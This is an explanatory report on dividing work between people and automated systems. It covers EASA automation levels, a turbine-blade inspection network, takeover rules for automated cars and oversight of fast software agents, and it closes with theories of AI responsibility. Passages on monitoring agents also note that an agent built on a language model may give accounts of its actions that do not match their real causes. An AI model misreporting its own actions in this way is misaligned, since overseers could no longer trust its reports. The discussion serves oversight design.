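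When the division can change, designers have to write down the rule for changing it as well as the roles themselves. Engineers have begun to automate such rules. Begum and Aqlan describe two methods, both of which researchers have tested in simulation. One is an "autonomous manager" that moves tasks between people and machines according to the people's workload and performance. The other calculates the allocation from models of the operator's trust and workload. An operator who receives a task this way needs to know about the transfer, and so does anyone who later has to find out who held the task.

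The categories are not yet law. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on Proposed Issue 03, the first issue to give guidance on Level 3. A parallel proposal from November 2025, NPA 2025-07, is closer to regulation. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each aviation domain.

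EASA rates how critical a system is separately from its level, because a Level 1 system that gives a pilot bad advice on landing may do more harm than a Level 2 system that tunes the radio. In 2024 it said that it would initially accept no components with supervised machine learning, which learns from labelled examples, at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft.

EASA does not regulate turbine factories, but its concept paper includes a use case on finding damage in ultrasonic and other images of aircraft parts, so its levels can fairly be applied to the blade system. The system is at Level 1 for regions it marks, because the inspector decides and acts, and close to Level 3B for regions it leaves unmarked, because the result takes effect without anyone's involvement. Fujitsu could reasonably object that the network makes no decisions, because people chose to treat unmarked regions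 as sound. In that case, the most important decision in the arrangement is a staffing rule, and a system's level does not record staffing rules.

A different principle from the September paper fits the case better. EASA says that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. In the blade example, an inspector verifies the regions that the network marks as suspicious, but nobody verifies the regions it marks as sound, so the network would have to be qualified to that standard for the second kind of output.

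### Interdependence analysis

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues set out a procedure for building robots around interdependence. The analyst breaks the job into subtasks and lists what each one requires. For each subtask, the analyst rates whether each party can do it reliably, can do it with some errors, can contribute only with help, or cannot do it at all. The analyst also rates whether help from the other parties is necessary, would make the result more reliable, would make the work faster, or is not available.

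The ratings lead to three kinds of design requirements. Observability means that each party can get the information it needs about the other and about the task. Predictability means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means that each can influence the other's actions. For example, if an inspector can make the network more reliable by correcting it, the designers have to provide a way to enter corrections.

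A table for the blade inspection might look like this. The ratings are rough judgements based on Maruyama's description, and the right-hand column lists what the inspector would need from the system.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can help | What the inspector must observe, predict and direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark suspicious regions | Network, with errors; inspector, slowly | Inspector, by reporting defects the network missed | Observe how strong the evidence was for each region; predict which defects the network tends to miss; make it mark more regions on a doubtful blade |
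| Judge a marked region | Inspector | Network, by pointing to the spot | Observe the image behind the mark; predict roughly how many marks a blade will have; reject a false alarm |
| Clear an unmarked region | Inspector; network, with errors | Each, by checking the other | Observe which regions narrowly escaped a mark; predict where misses are likely; open any region and read it |
| Notice a new kind of defect | Inspector, after seeing enough of the blade | Network, by marking images unlike its training data | Observe a sample of ordinary regions; predict when a change in production may bring new flaws; ask for retraining |

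The third row shows the task that the blade factory assigned to nobody. Both parties could do it and each could improve the other's work, but the line can keep moving without the inspector's help. Johnson and colleagues distinguish help that a performer must have from help that only improves the work. A company that wants to save time can easily cut the second kind, because the factory keeps producing blades and the loss shows up later, if at all.

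Any subtask missing from the list will also be missing from the table. An analyst who listed the software's steps would write "convert data", "find defects" and "display marks", and miss the third row, because the software does nothing further with regions it leaves unmarked. The analyst would find this row by starting from the goal of finding the defects in the whole blade and asking what has to happen to every part of it.

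Johnson and colleagues cite their team's result in the Virtual Robotics Challenge as evidence for the method. In this competition, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams controlled a simulated robot through disaster-response tasks. Their team used the method and came first out of 26. The win suggests that the method is practical under pressure, but it does not show how much the method contributed, because the teams also differed in programming skill, software and experience.

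Independent evidence is limited. Begum and Aqlan found 149 relevant papers on dividing tasks in human–machine teams and selected 17 for close reading. Their source for coactive design is a 2021 doctoral dissertation on search and rescue from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Several of the other frameworks they describe have been tested only in simulation. They conclude that future research should look for the mechanisms that connect a team's inputs to its outputs.

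Effort is also a concern, because a cockpit or an operating theatre could need hundreds of rows, and each rating calls for someone who knows the job well. The SafeTeam Consortium offers a method that takes less effort, for organisations without human-factors specialists. The organisation models the existing system and its tasks, designs the division of work, and then assesses the risks of the new design. The consortium's stated aim is 80% of the result for 20% of the cost. It developed the method alongside two of its own aviation projects, mainly for changes to an existing system, where staff already know the work. A company that deploys a general-purpose AI agent may not know the agent's tasks until users start assigning them, which leaves little for either method to analyse beforehand.

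An interdependence table also doesn't specify who has final authority, for example when the inspector and the network can both clear a region but disagree. EASA's categories do, so a standard could sensibly use the table to find the tasks and the categories to record who makes the final decision on each.

### Roles outside the team

Fujitsu trained the network, and the manufacturer's management presumably set the inspectors' working rules, but neither would appear in a table of who inspects the blade. ISO/IEC 5339, SC 42's guidelines for AI applications, covers both. For each party, the analyst fills in who it is, what it does, how, when and where it takes part, and why. Maruyama did this for the blade case from a committee draft of the standard:

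| Perspective | Role | Who it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make | Producer | Fujitsu | Is responsible for the entire system |
| Make | Data provider | Scanner vendor | Provides data from the scanners |
| Make | Developer | Fujitsu | Develops the AI system and trains the model |
| Make | Application provider | Fujitsu | Provides the finished system as an application |
| Use | Customer | Blade manufacturer | (blank) |
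| Use | User | Quality controllers and inspectors | (blank) |
| Impact | Community | Utility companies, turbine users and neighbours | (blank) |
| Impact | Regulators and policy makers | The European Commission's department for the internal market | (blank) |

The list includes the scanner vendor, whose data the whole system depends on, and the neighbours, who would be affected if a blade broke. But the column for what each party does is blank for everyone outside the "make" group. Elsewhere, the slides describe the inspectors' task of examining marked regions, but not the manufacturer's task, although the manufacturer employs the inspectors and is the obvious party to decide what they read.

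In the row for "when", Maruyama enters "Deploy, Operate, Monitor" for the application provider, the manufacturer, the inspectors, the community and the regulators. All of them are present while the system needs monitoring, but the entry doesn't specify what each should monitor. They can't all monitor the same things, since people who live next to a turbine, for example, can hardly check the accuracy of a neural network in a factory.

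The slides are inconsistent even about the makers' roles. In one part, the producer deploys the solution and the provider develops the AI system. In another, a separate developer builds the system and the provider deploys it. Fujitsu holds all three roles, so the inconsistency doesn't matter in this case. If three companies held them, each could point to a passage that assigned development, and perhaps the choice of how readily the network marks a region, to another company.

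SC 42's terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, adds to the confusion. It lists the roles of provider, producer, customer, partner, subject and relevant authorities, with no separate heading for developers or the community. The EU AI Act also gives "provider" a legal meaning that these standards don't reproduce. A company that uses the standards to write a contract should name each party and its task, and use the role titles only as headings.

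### The regions that nobody examines

Maruyama defines coverage as the proportion of defects that the system reports, and split as the proportion of the blade that it marks for inspection. With coverage just above 95%, up to five of every 100 defects may lie in the four-fifths of the blade that nobody inspects.

It is unclear whether this is worse than the old arrangement. Inspectors who spend six hours on one scan must miss defects too, but Maruyama gives no miss rate for them. He lists matching accredited ultrasonic engineers on critical defects as a challenge for the system, so the network may not do so yet. The five missed defects could be trivial wrinkles or serious enough to break a blade.

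The benefit is also less certain than it looks. The claimed saving is almost 32,000 hours a year, but the possible maximum is 24,000. The higher figure would fit eight hours per blade instead of six. Eight hours is a full working day, and the old rate was one blade a day, so perhaps someone counted full working days instead of the hours of reading given in the slides.

The 80% cut in reading time may be an inference. Maruyama attributes it to the split of under 20%, which assumes that every region takes equally long to read. But the marked regions are the suspicious ones, and an inspector probably spends longer on them. If they took twice as long per metre as ordinary regions, the marked fifth of the blade would account for a third of the original reading time, and the saving would be about two-thirds.

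The manufacturer could close the gap by having inspectors also read a random share of the unmarked regions. If inspectors find every defect in what they read, missed defects are spread evenly, and reading time is proportional to length, the trade looks like this for a six-hour blade:

| Share of unmarked regions read | Share of blade read | Reading time | Defects missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
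| None | 20% | 1 h 12 min | 5 |
| 5% | 24% | 1 h 26 min | 4.75 |
| 25% | 40% | 2 h 24 min | 3.75 |
| 50% | 60% | 3 h 36 min | 2.5 |
| All | 100% | 6 h | 0 |

Reading regions at random is an inefficient way to catch defects. Inspectors would have to triple their reading time to halve the number of defects missed. They would do better to read the unmarked regions that the network scored closest to being marked, if its scores help show where its mistakes are.

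A small random sample is still worth having because it shows whether the coverage figure holds. Maruyama says that the system lacks robustness and needs continuous validation, meaning monitoring and retraining, for instance after a change in the production process. However, inspectors who read only marked regions can report false alarms but not missed defects. If coverage fell from 95% to 85%, their records would show only a modest drop in the number of defects found, which could equally mean that the factory had started making better blades.

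If the factory's blades had one defect each on average, a network with 95% coverage would miss about 250 defects a year, and a 5% sample would find about a dozen of them. If the sample found 25, someone would have good reason to stop and retrain the network. Checking the sample takes an average of 14 minutes per blade across all blades, or roughly 1,200 of the up to 24,000 hours saved each year.

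This only works if someone is assigned to do the sampling. The manufacturer has to give inspectors the time and authority to open unmarked regions, and an inspector who finds a miss needs a named person to report it to. Someone at Fujitsu or the manufacturer has to decide how many misses are too many and what happens to blades that have already shipped. Maruyama writes that the case offers opportunities to standardise "empowerment and escalation" in human–machine teams. He doesn't define either word, but these duties would be a reasonable place to start.

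## How control passes between machine and human

If a person's role includes taking over from a machine, designers have to plan how control will pass to that person and how long this will take. An inspector who doubts the blade network can spend an hour examining an unmarked region, but a driver on a motorway has to work out what is wrong while the car keeps moving.

SC 42 has already published a document on this subject, though its three projects on teaming remain unpublished. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under technical development. It applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI systems, and SC 42 intended it mainly as guidance.

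### Control, controllability and transfer

The specification takes its definition of control from engineering. Controlling a system means monitoring its output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting any mismatch. A controller is an authorised human "or another external agent" that does this, so one machine may control another.

Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in how it works. The system must show the controller what state it is in, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A car with a blank dashboard may fail the first requirement, and a car that doesn't respond to the brake pedal fails the second. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so a system can meet both requirements without a competent person overseeing it.

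Controllers act through control points, such as a switch or a software function. In a control transfer, the new controller takes over these points (engagement) and the old one releases them (disengagement). A driver who takes the wheel on a straight road has received control before making any correction. If the machine releases the steering before the driver has hold of it, nobody is steering. If the driver takes hold first, the two may briefly steer against each other.

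Driving rules use "control" a little differently from ISO/IEC, which treats the AI system as the thing being controlled and never as its own controller. In driving rules, the AI and the driver take turns controlling the car. The sequence of engagement and disengagement is the same in both cases.

The specification covers four areas, beginning with what a controller can observe. Designers should define states that are meaningful for the system's purpose, observable by qualified people, and long enough to test or act on. A state is safe if it neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states, including uncertain ones, are unsafe. Some states of a deep learning system may remain unidentified because nobody can list all of the model's possible outputs in advance.

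A system can fail at its task and still be in a safe state. ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. The applicant might reasonably call that an unwanted consequence, so whether a state is safe depends on which people the designers consider when they assess consequences.

A controller changes a system's state by giving it an instruction, but the change can fail. The system can then return to its original state and try again, which takes time and energy. But it can't always undo what it has done to its surroundings, as when a factory machine has already cut the material.

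The second area is the process and cost of a transfer, where cost includes time, energy, materials and outside effects. Ideally, a transfer interrupts both the system and the person as little as possible. Time is usually the scarcest resource for a driver, but false alarms also matter because a driver who has answered several may be slower to answer the next.

The third area is uncertainty during the transfer. The car may be unable to detect whether the driver has looked up, and the driver may not know whether the car is still steering. Designers should remove or reduce this uncertainty. Uncertain states count as unsafe, so a car that can't determine who is steering is in an unsafe state even if it is in the middle of its lane.

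The specification provides for verification and validation through functional tests, which check whether a feature works, and non-functional tests, which check qualities such as speed. It also includes retrospective validation, which usually means judging a system from records of its actual use. A steering test might show that the car always releases the wheel when the driver turns it, without showing how long drivers need before they can steer safely.

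### The steps of a handover on the road

SAE J3016, which ISO and the engineering body SAE publish together, defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 2, the driver must supervise all the time. The UN rules on driver control assistance, available on EUR-Lex, place such systems at this level. At Level 3, a person called the fallback-ready user is on call to drive. At Level 4, the user need not take over, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*.

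The Level 3 user may stop watching the road but must be qualified and able to drive. The user must also be receptive to a request to intervene or to an obvious failure. J3016 compares this receptiveness to hearing a telephone ring, which people notice without monitoring the telephone. The comparison works for noticing the alert, but the driver must then find out where the other cars are.

J3016 classifies systems and sets no performance requirements. Under J3016, a Level 3 system is expected to give the driver a timely request to take over and then disengage after an appropriate time, but the document gives no figures. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, provides them. These systems steer, accelerate and brake on roads with a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation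 took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h.

The car asks its driver to take over by issuing a "transition demand". The main steps are:

| Step | What Regulation 157 requires of the car |
|---|---|
| Detect the need | Recognise when the driver must take over; ask well ahead of a planned event such as a motorway exit, and at once after detecting an unplanned event or a failure |
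| Alert | Issue the demand, suspend films and other non-driving activities on built-in screens, and escalate the warning within 4 seconds |
| Allow the driver to regain awareness | Keep driving, more slowly if necessary |
| Hand over | Switch off when the driver deliberately deactivates the system, or overrides it while holding the steering wheel |
| Confirm | Ensure that the driver is in control of the steering, for example by detecting a hand on the wheel |
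| Fall back | If the driver doesn't respond, start a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand, and stop |

The third step is the weak point of the sequence. The car can confirm that the driver has a hand on the wheel, but the driver may not yet have noticed a lorry in the next lane.

The car also has to check beforehand that the driver is available. It issues a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must find at least two signs of availability within the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a conscious head movement. These checks may well catch a sleeping driver, but a driver absorbed in a film still blinks and could pass them.

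If the signs from the driver stop, the car warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before it issues the transition demand. Suppose a driver loses consciousness at 130 km/h and the car uses every interval in full: 30 seconds to notice, 15 seconds of warning, 10 seconds of transition demand, and about 9 seconds of braking at the usual maximum of 4 metres per second squared. The car stops 64 seconds after the driver's last sign, having travelled just over two kilometres, so it has to be able to drive safely by itself for that long.

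### Whether ten seconds is enough

For a planned event, United Nations rules require the car to issue a takeover request early enough to stop before the event even if the driver doesn't respond. Suppose the car holds its speed for 10 seconds while it waits for a response, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At 60 km/h, it covers about 167 metres while waiting and 35 while braking, for a total of about 201 metres in 14 seconds. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres while waiting and 163 while braking, for a total of about 524 metres in 19 seconds. At the higher speed, the car must therefore issue the request more than half a kilometre before the event, unless it slows down while it waits.

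Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control of an automated car in non-urgent situations. The median time was about 4.6 seconds (range 2 to 26) when drivers had been monitoring the system and about 6.1 seconds (range 3 to 21) when they had been reading a newspaper. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, with averages for individual experimental conditions ranging from under 1 second to almost 20.

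The table converts these times into distance at constant speed:

| Event | Seconds after the demand | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response across Zhang and colleagues' studies | 2.7 | 45 m | 98 m |
| Latest escalation of the warning | 4 | 67 m | 144 m |
| Median response, monitoring | 4.6 | 77 m | 166 m |
| Median response, reading | 6.1 | 102 m | 220 m |
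| Earliest normal start of the minimum risk manoeuvre | 10 | 167 m | 361 m |
| Slowest response, reading | 21 | 350 m | 758 m |
| Slowest response, monitoring | 26 | 433 m | 939 m |

Ten seconds is well above all the averages in the table but much shorter than the slowest responses. The two slowest drivers took longer than even the 19 seconds that a car at 130 km/h may need to stop, so the car would already be stationary when they responded.

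The slow times may overstate the danger, because Eriksson and Stanton's drivers were under no time pressure and some may have finished a sentence before taking over. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster when the situation is urgent and when they can hear or feel the alert, and more slowly when they are holding a device or looking at something other than the road. The fast times may understate the danger, because they measure when drivers start to act, and a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds may steer badly.

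Small experiments also provide little evidence about rare failures. If all 26 drivers in a study responded within 10 seconds, up to about 11% of similar drivers could still take longer, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 take longer would require about 3,000 independent trials with no failures. Records from cars in use could cover that many cases. Regulation 157 requires a data recorder that shows how the system and driver interacted, and these records could be used for retrospective validation.

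People can reliably fill a role that includes taking over from a machine only if even slow responders have enough time. The time available runs from the alert until the last moment the person could still prevent the harm. The time needed includes noticing the alert, understanding the situation, choosing what to do and doing it. Comparing the time available with an average response time is not enough, because if it equals the median, half of all responses come too late. Even if only 1% are too slow, a fleet that makes 100,000 handovers a day will have 1,000 late ones.

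The slowest response designers should plan for depends on what happens when the person is late. If a driver is late to take over for a motorway exit, the car will have stopped or begun to stop, which may be tolerable if it happens rarely. But stopping also carries risk. Under the regulation, the car should stop in the place that most reduces risk in the circumstances, which may be the lane it is already in, with traffic approaching from behind. Such a stop might not count as a safe state under ISO/IEC's definition.

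The condition fails for sudden obstacles. If a load falls from a truck 200 metres ahead of a car doing 130 km/h, the car would reach it in 5.5 seconds, before the median newspaper reader had responded. If the car detects the load immediately and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in about 130 metres. United Nations rules leave this to the machine, which must keep managing the situation after it issues the demand. This is sensible because the driver may help but can't be relied on to do so.

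Handing over control is harder after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a sudden drop in tyre pressure. The car may begin its minimum risk manoeuvre at once and may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements. It must then aim for a safe handover to the driver, who is not guaranteed 10 seconds to take over. A human backup would be most valuable in this case, but the driver may also have the least time to get ready to help. Whether the driver should be liable for a resulting crash is a separate question.

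### The newer rules on automated driving

According to the Council of the European Union, proposals for the June 2026 session of the UN's vehicle-standards forum included amendments to Regulation 157, so manufacturers need to check the numbers above against any later amendments.

At the same session, the forum approved broader rules for automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of the two instruments, UN Regulation 185, isn't in force yet. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

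The new rules rely less on fixed tests. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, which the authorities review. This could produce better time budgets than a single number for all cars, since a manufacturer could give a driver who is reading more time than one who is watching the road. But reviewers would need to require evidence about slow drivers, because a safety case built on average response times would look reassuring but leave out the people most at risk.

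The rules also separate features that rely on a fallback user from those that don't. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) calls the second kind ADSF-2 and explains that it has no fallback response that requires such a user, even if people are in the car. Designers have removed the take-over role from these features, so they don't depend on a passenger who may be asleep.

Several governments already want to tighten the handover rules in Regulation 185, which has not yet taken effect. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises proposals from September and October 2026 by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. One would require a car that relies on a fallback user to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop on the shoulder, instead of requesting a handover when the user would have too little time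 to get ready.

The proposals would also clarify when a handover started by the system begins, which their sponsors say the existing text doesn't clearly define. An advance notice would prepare the user but not count as the start. Without an agreed start, two manufacturers could both promise 10 seconds and give drivers quite different amounts of time to respond.

Another proposal addresses the user's awareness, which a hand on the wheel can't confirm. A user would count as "suitably engaged" only when physically in a position to use the controls and after responding appropriately to the transfer. The user's gaze could move between several areas relevant to driving rather than stay on one. The car would gradually reduce its own steering and braking as the user took over, so the user would no longer have to take full control in a single step. The car could increase its steering and braking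 again if the vehicle's response became unsafe.

This also gives the machine some authority to assess the person. For features without a fallback user, the same governments propose that a handover begin only if the system can establish that the user is available to drive. This makes sense if a passenger has just woken up and pressed the wrong button, but it is riskier if the passenger has seen a danger that the car has not detected. Regulation 157, by contrast, starts from the principle that the driver can override the system at any time. A specification for a team should state whether the person or the machine prevails when the person wants control but the machine assesses them as unready.

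### Software agents that act faster than people read

Many software agents leave people much less time to intervene than a car does. If an agent takes one action per second and records each in 20 words, it produces 1,200 words a minute, about five times as many as an adult typically reads. After ten minutes, someone who reads without a break still has 40 minutes of reading left. They can stop the agent with a button, but any particular action will usually have taken effect before they read about it.

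ISO/IEC recommends that a state last long enough for someone to test it or act on it. If the controller is a person, the state has to last long enough for a person to do so. If an agent spends half a second in a state called "about to delete files", a monitoring program may detect that state, but its user would not have time to act on it.

Designers can often make software wait for a person, unlike a car. An agent can prepare a payment and hold it until someone approves it, so that person can take as long as they need. Designers could reserve such pauses for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending money, and let the agent continue with drafts and searches.

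Pausing an agent can cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in neither the old system nor the new one. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the agent pause only between what ISO/IEC calls atomic operations, which a system performs either completely or not at all. But no such technique can recall an email that a customer has already read. Waiting may also cause harm when a trading agent has open positions or an agent is defending a network against an attack in progress.

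Someone also needs to have time to respond when an agent pauses for approval. If each approval takes four minutes of careful reading, one person can handle at most 15 an hour with no breaks or other work. A company running ten agents that each ask three times an hour needs two hours of review for every hour of operation, so a single reviewer will either fall behind or read less. Designers therefore have to check the total workload as well as the time available for each decision, as they would for an operator supervising several vehicles.

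When neither waiting nor faster reading is possible, the immediate controller probably has to be another machine. ISO/IEC's definition of a controller allows this. A separate program could, within milliseconds, block payments above a set limit or halt an agent that tries to reach a forbidden server. People would set the limits beforehand and investigate the halts afterwards. The program may miss a harmful action that its designers didn't foresee, so this arrangement is weaker than competent human control would be if there were time for it. The European draft standard on human oversight has separate provisions for cases where real-time intervention is infeasible. An accurate job description for these cases would include setting limits and investigating halts, but not taking over.

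## Who is responsible and who is accountable

A person who sets limits for a software agent but can't stop its individual actions may still be blamed when one of them does harm. Whether that is fair depends on what the person was responsible for, and in what sense. Maruyama describes Fujitsu as "responsible for the entire system" that inspects the turbine blades. If a blade breaks, "responsible" could mean that Fujitsu had the job of keeping the system working, that its network caused the failure, that it must explain what went wrong, or that it has to pay. Fujitsu could accept that it had the job and still deny the other three claims.

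### Four meanings of "responsible"

A task is work assigned to a person or a machine. The blade network's task is to mark suspicious regions, and the inspector's task is to judge them. Someone with no task can also cause harm, such as a visitor who trips over a cable and shuts down the scanner.

Causing an outcome means making a difference to whether it happens. If the network fails to mark a defect and the blade later breaks there, the miss is one cause. The manufacturer's instruction to skip unmarked regions is another, because an inspector who checked the whole blade might have found the defect. Causing an outcome is not enough to deserve blame for it, since a storm can also break a blade.

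Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a manager. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, a company that publishes a frank account of an accident is not accountable if nobody can question or penalise it.

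Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty, and it doesn't always require fault. Employers often have to pay for damage their staff cause at work, even if managers did nothing wrong.

The table applies all four meanings to a defect that the network missed in a region the inspector had orders to skip:

| Meaning | The network | The inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Had the task | Yes: it had to mark suspicious regions | No: the task covered only marked regions |
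| Caused the outcome | Yes: its miss let the defect through | Barely: by following the instruction |
| Is accountable | No: it cannot justify the miss, and no penalty would matter to it | For verdicts on marked regions, but not for the instruction |
| Is liable | No: it is not a legal person and owns nothing | Rarely in person; the manufacturer or Fujitsu is more likely to pay |

An agent built on a language model may seem more accountable than the blade network because it can answer questions about what it did. But its answers may not describe what caused the action, and, like the AI agent Kevin, it has nothing to lose from a penalty. A person and a machine can therefore share tasks and both contribute to an outcome, but they can't share accountability or liability. A company that writes "shared responsibility" into a policy should specify which of these it means.

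Accountability is hard to divide even among people. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decision that none of them seems answerable for it. A forum can respond by holding to account the whole organisation, its leaders, any member on behalf of the rest, or each person for their own contribution. Judging each person's contribution is the fairest approach for a human–machine team, but investigators then have to find out who chose the network's threshold, who wrote the rule about unmarked regions and who knew how often the network missed things. Holding the company to account is much easier, but the manager who wrote the rule may then escape notice.

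### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that even a thorough investigation may find nobody to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine is responsible for its design, and the operator for using it properly. A learning machine can change the rules it follows while it operates, so neither can fully predict what it will do. Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

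Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have made clear they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could choose the wrong target. The commander sent it but did not choose whom it attacked. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths.

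The argument has this form:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control over, or foresight of, what a learning system does.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the harm it does.

"Responsible" here means deserving moral blame. A person can be accountable without being responsible, as when an official who acted well has to explain a failure to a parliamentary committee.

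In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the second premise. He argues that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm even if they don't choose its individual actions. Roughly, they have control if the harm would follow from their order in a range of circumstances and would not occur without it. Officers control the actions of human soldiers in much the same way. A defender of the gap could reply that commanders then control whether to send the weapon, but not whom it kills. If the aircraft almost always attacks legitimate targets, its attack on the surrendering soldiers doesn't reliably follow from the order.

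The premise's claim about foresight is weaker. Anyone who knows that the network's coverage is just above 95% can foresee that it will miss some defects, even if nobody at the blade factory can foresee which ones. Whoever tells inspectors to skip unmarked regions has accepted those misses, so not knowing which blade would break is a poor excuse.

The premise is more convincing when a system fails in a way that nobody had reason to test for. But ordinary machines sometimes fail this way too, and people call those failures accidents. The gap is a new problem only if learning systems fail this way much more often, or so seriously that society can't treat the failures as accidents. That is possible, but a philosophical argument can't establish how machines behave.

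In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard questions the narrow idea of responsibility behind the first and third premises. He regards responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can extend to new technology. After a harmful act, they can ask for reasons, trace the fault and change the system to prevent a repeat. They can direct some of these responses at the machine itself. This gives people much of what they want after an accident, but someone whose relative died may also want a wrongdoer to understand and regret what they did, which adjusting a machine can't provide.

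Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci accept that there is a problem but think that a single gap describes it badly. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes these:

| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm |
| Moral accountability | People who understand the system well enough to explain their part in what it did |
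| Public accountability | Officials who can explain to citizens decisions made with AI |
| Active responsibility | Engineers and others who know their duties to prevent harm and have reason to fulfil them |

Learning algorithms are only one cause of these gaps. Even when software is simple, an official may be unable to explain a decision because the supplier keeps the software secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat lack of control as something designers can partly fix. They want systems to respond to the relevant human reasons, and they want at least one person involved in designing or using each system to understand what it can do and their moral responsibility for it. The obvious objection is that this could be expensive, since a company that buys an agent because it works faster than its staff may have nobody who understands in enough detail what it does.

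Lawmakers can require a company to pay whether or not it was at fault, and they can decide who has to answer an investigator's questions, but they can't make someone deserve blame. The argument therefore seems too strong as a general claim about learning systems, though it seems plausible for some unforeseeable failures. Where it holds, the right response is to compensate the victims without looking for someone to blame.

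### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often find someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control, and this protects the technological system and the companies behind it.

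One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew let the plane stall. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that automation had given pilots less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in confusing conditions. The pilots did make serious mistakes, and they were a crumple zone only if their share of the blame was larger than their share of control, which is hard to establish for any single accident.

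Elish relies on a few accident histories that she chose to illustrate the idea, so her work can't establish how common the problem is. The bank-loan experiment described earlier gives some support to the idea, since participants held the human more responsible for harm when the partner was an AI. But they were rating a fictional scenario, and courts have more evidence and stricter rules.

The crumple zone and the responsibility gap can occur together, though they may look like opposites. Nobody may have had enough control over a failure to deserve the blame, but people may still blame the nearest person because they want someone to answer for it.

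A company can create a crumple zone unintentionally. Suppose the lone reviewer of ten agents has two hours of approvals to read every hour. The reviewer starts to skim and lets a fraudulent payment through. The company can show that a person approved the payment, but that person never had time to do the job properly. The same problem arises if employees lack the information to judge a payment or the authority to refuse one. Before blaming someone, an investigator should find out whether a careful person in that job could have prevented the harm.

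### How laws and standards allocate duties

The EU AI Act divides most duties for high-risk AI systems between the provider and the deployer. Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, suspend it if a serious risk appears and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also make sure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but only as far as they control the data.

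The deployer must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), by the German electrical engineering association, advises deployers to make these people "aware of their high level of responsibility". That wording needs care because Article 26 gives the overseers a task but places the legal duty on the deployer. An overseer who ignores an alarm may still have to answer to their employer, and possibly to a court under national law. But a deployer that provides too little training can't meet its own duty by telling overseers how responsible they are.

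Article 25 deals with companies whose role changes. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- modifies the system substantially and it remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

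An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use, would take on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. This puts the duties on the party that chose the high-risk use. However, a small employer may not realise it has become a provider, and may be unable to document a model that another company trained.

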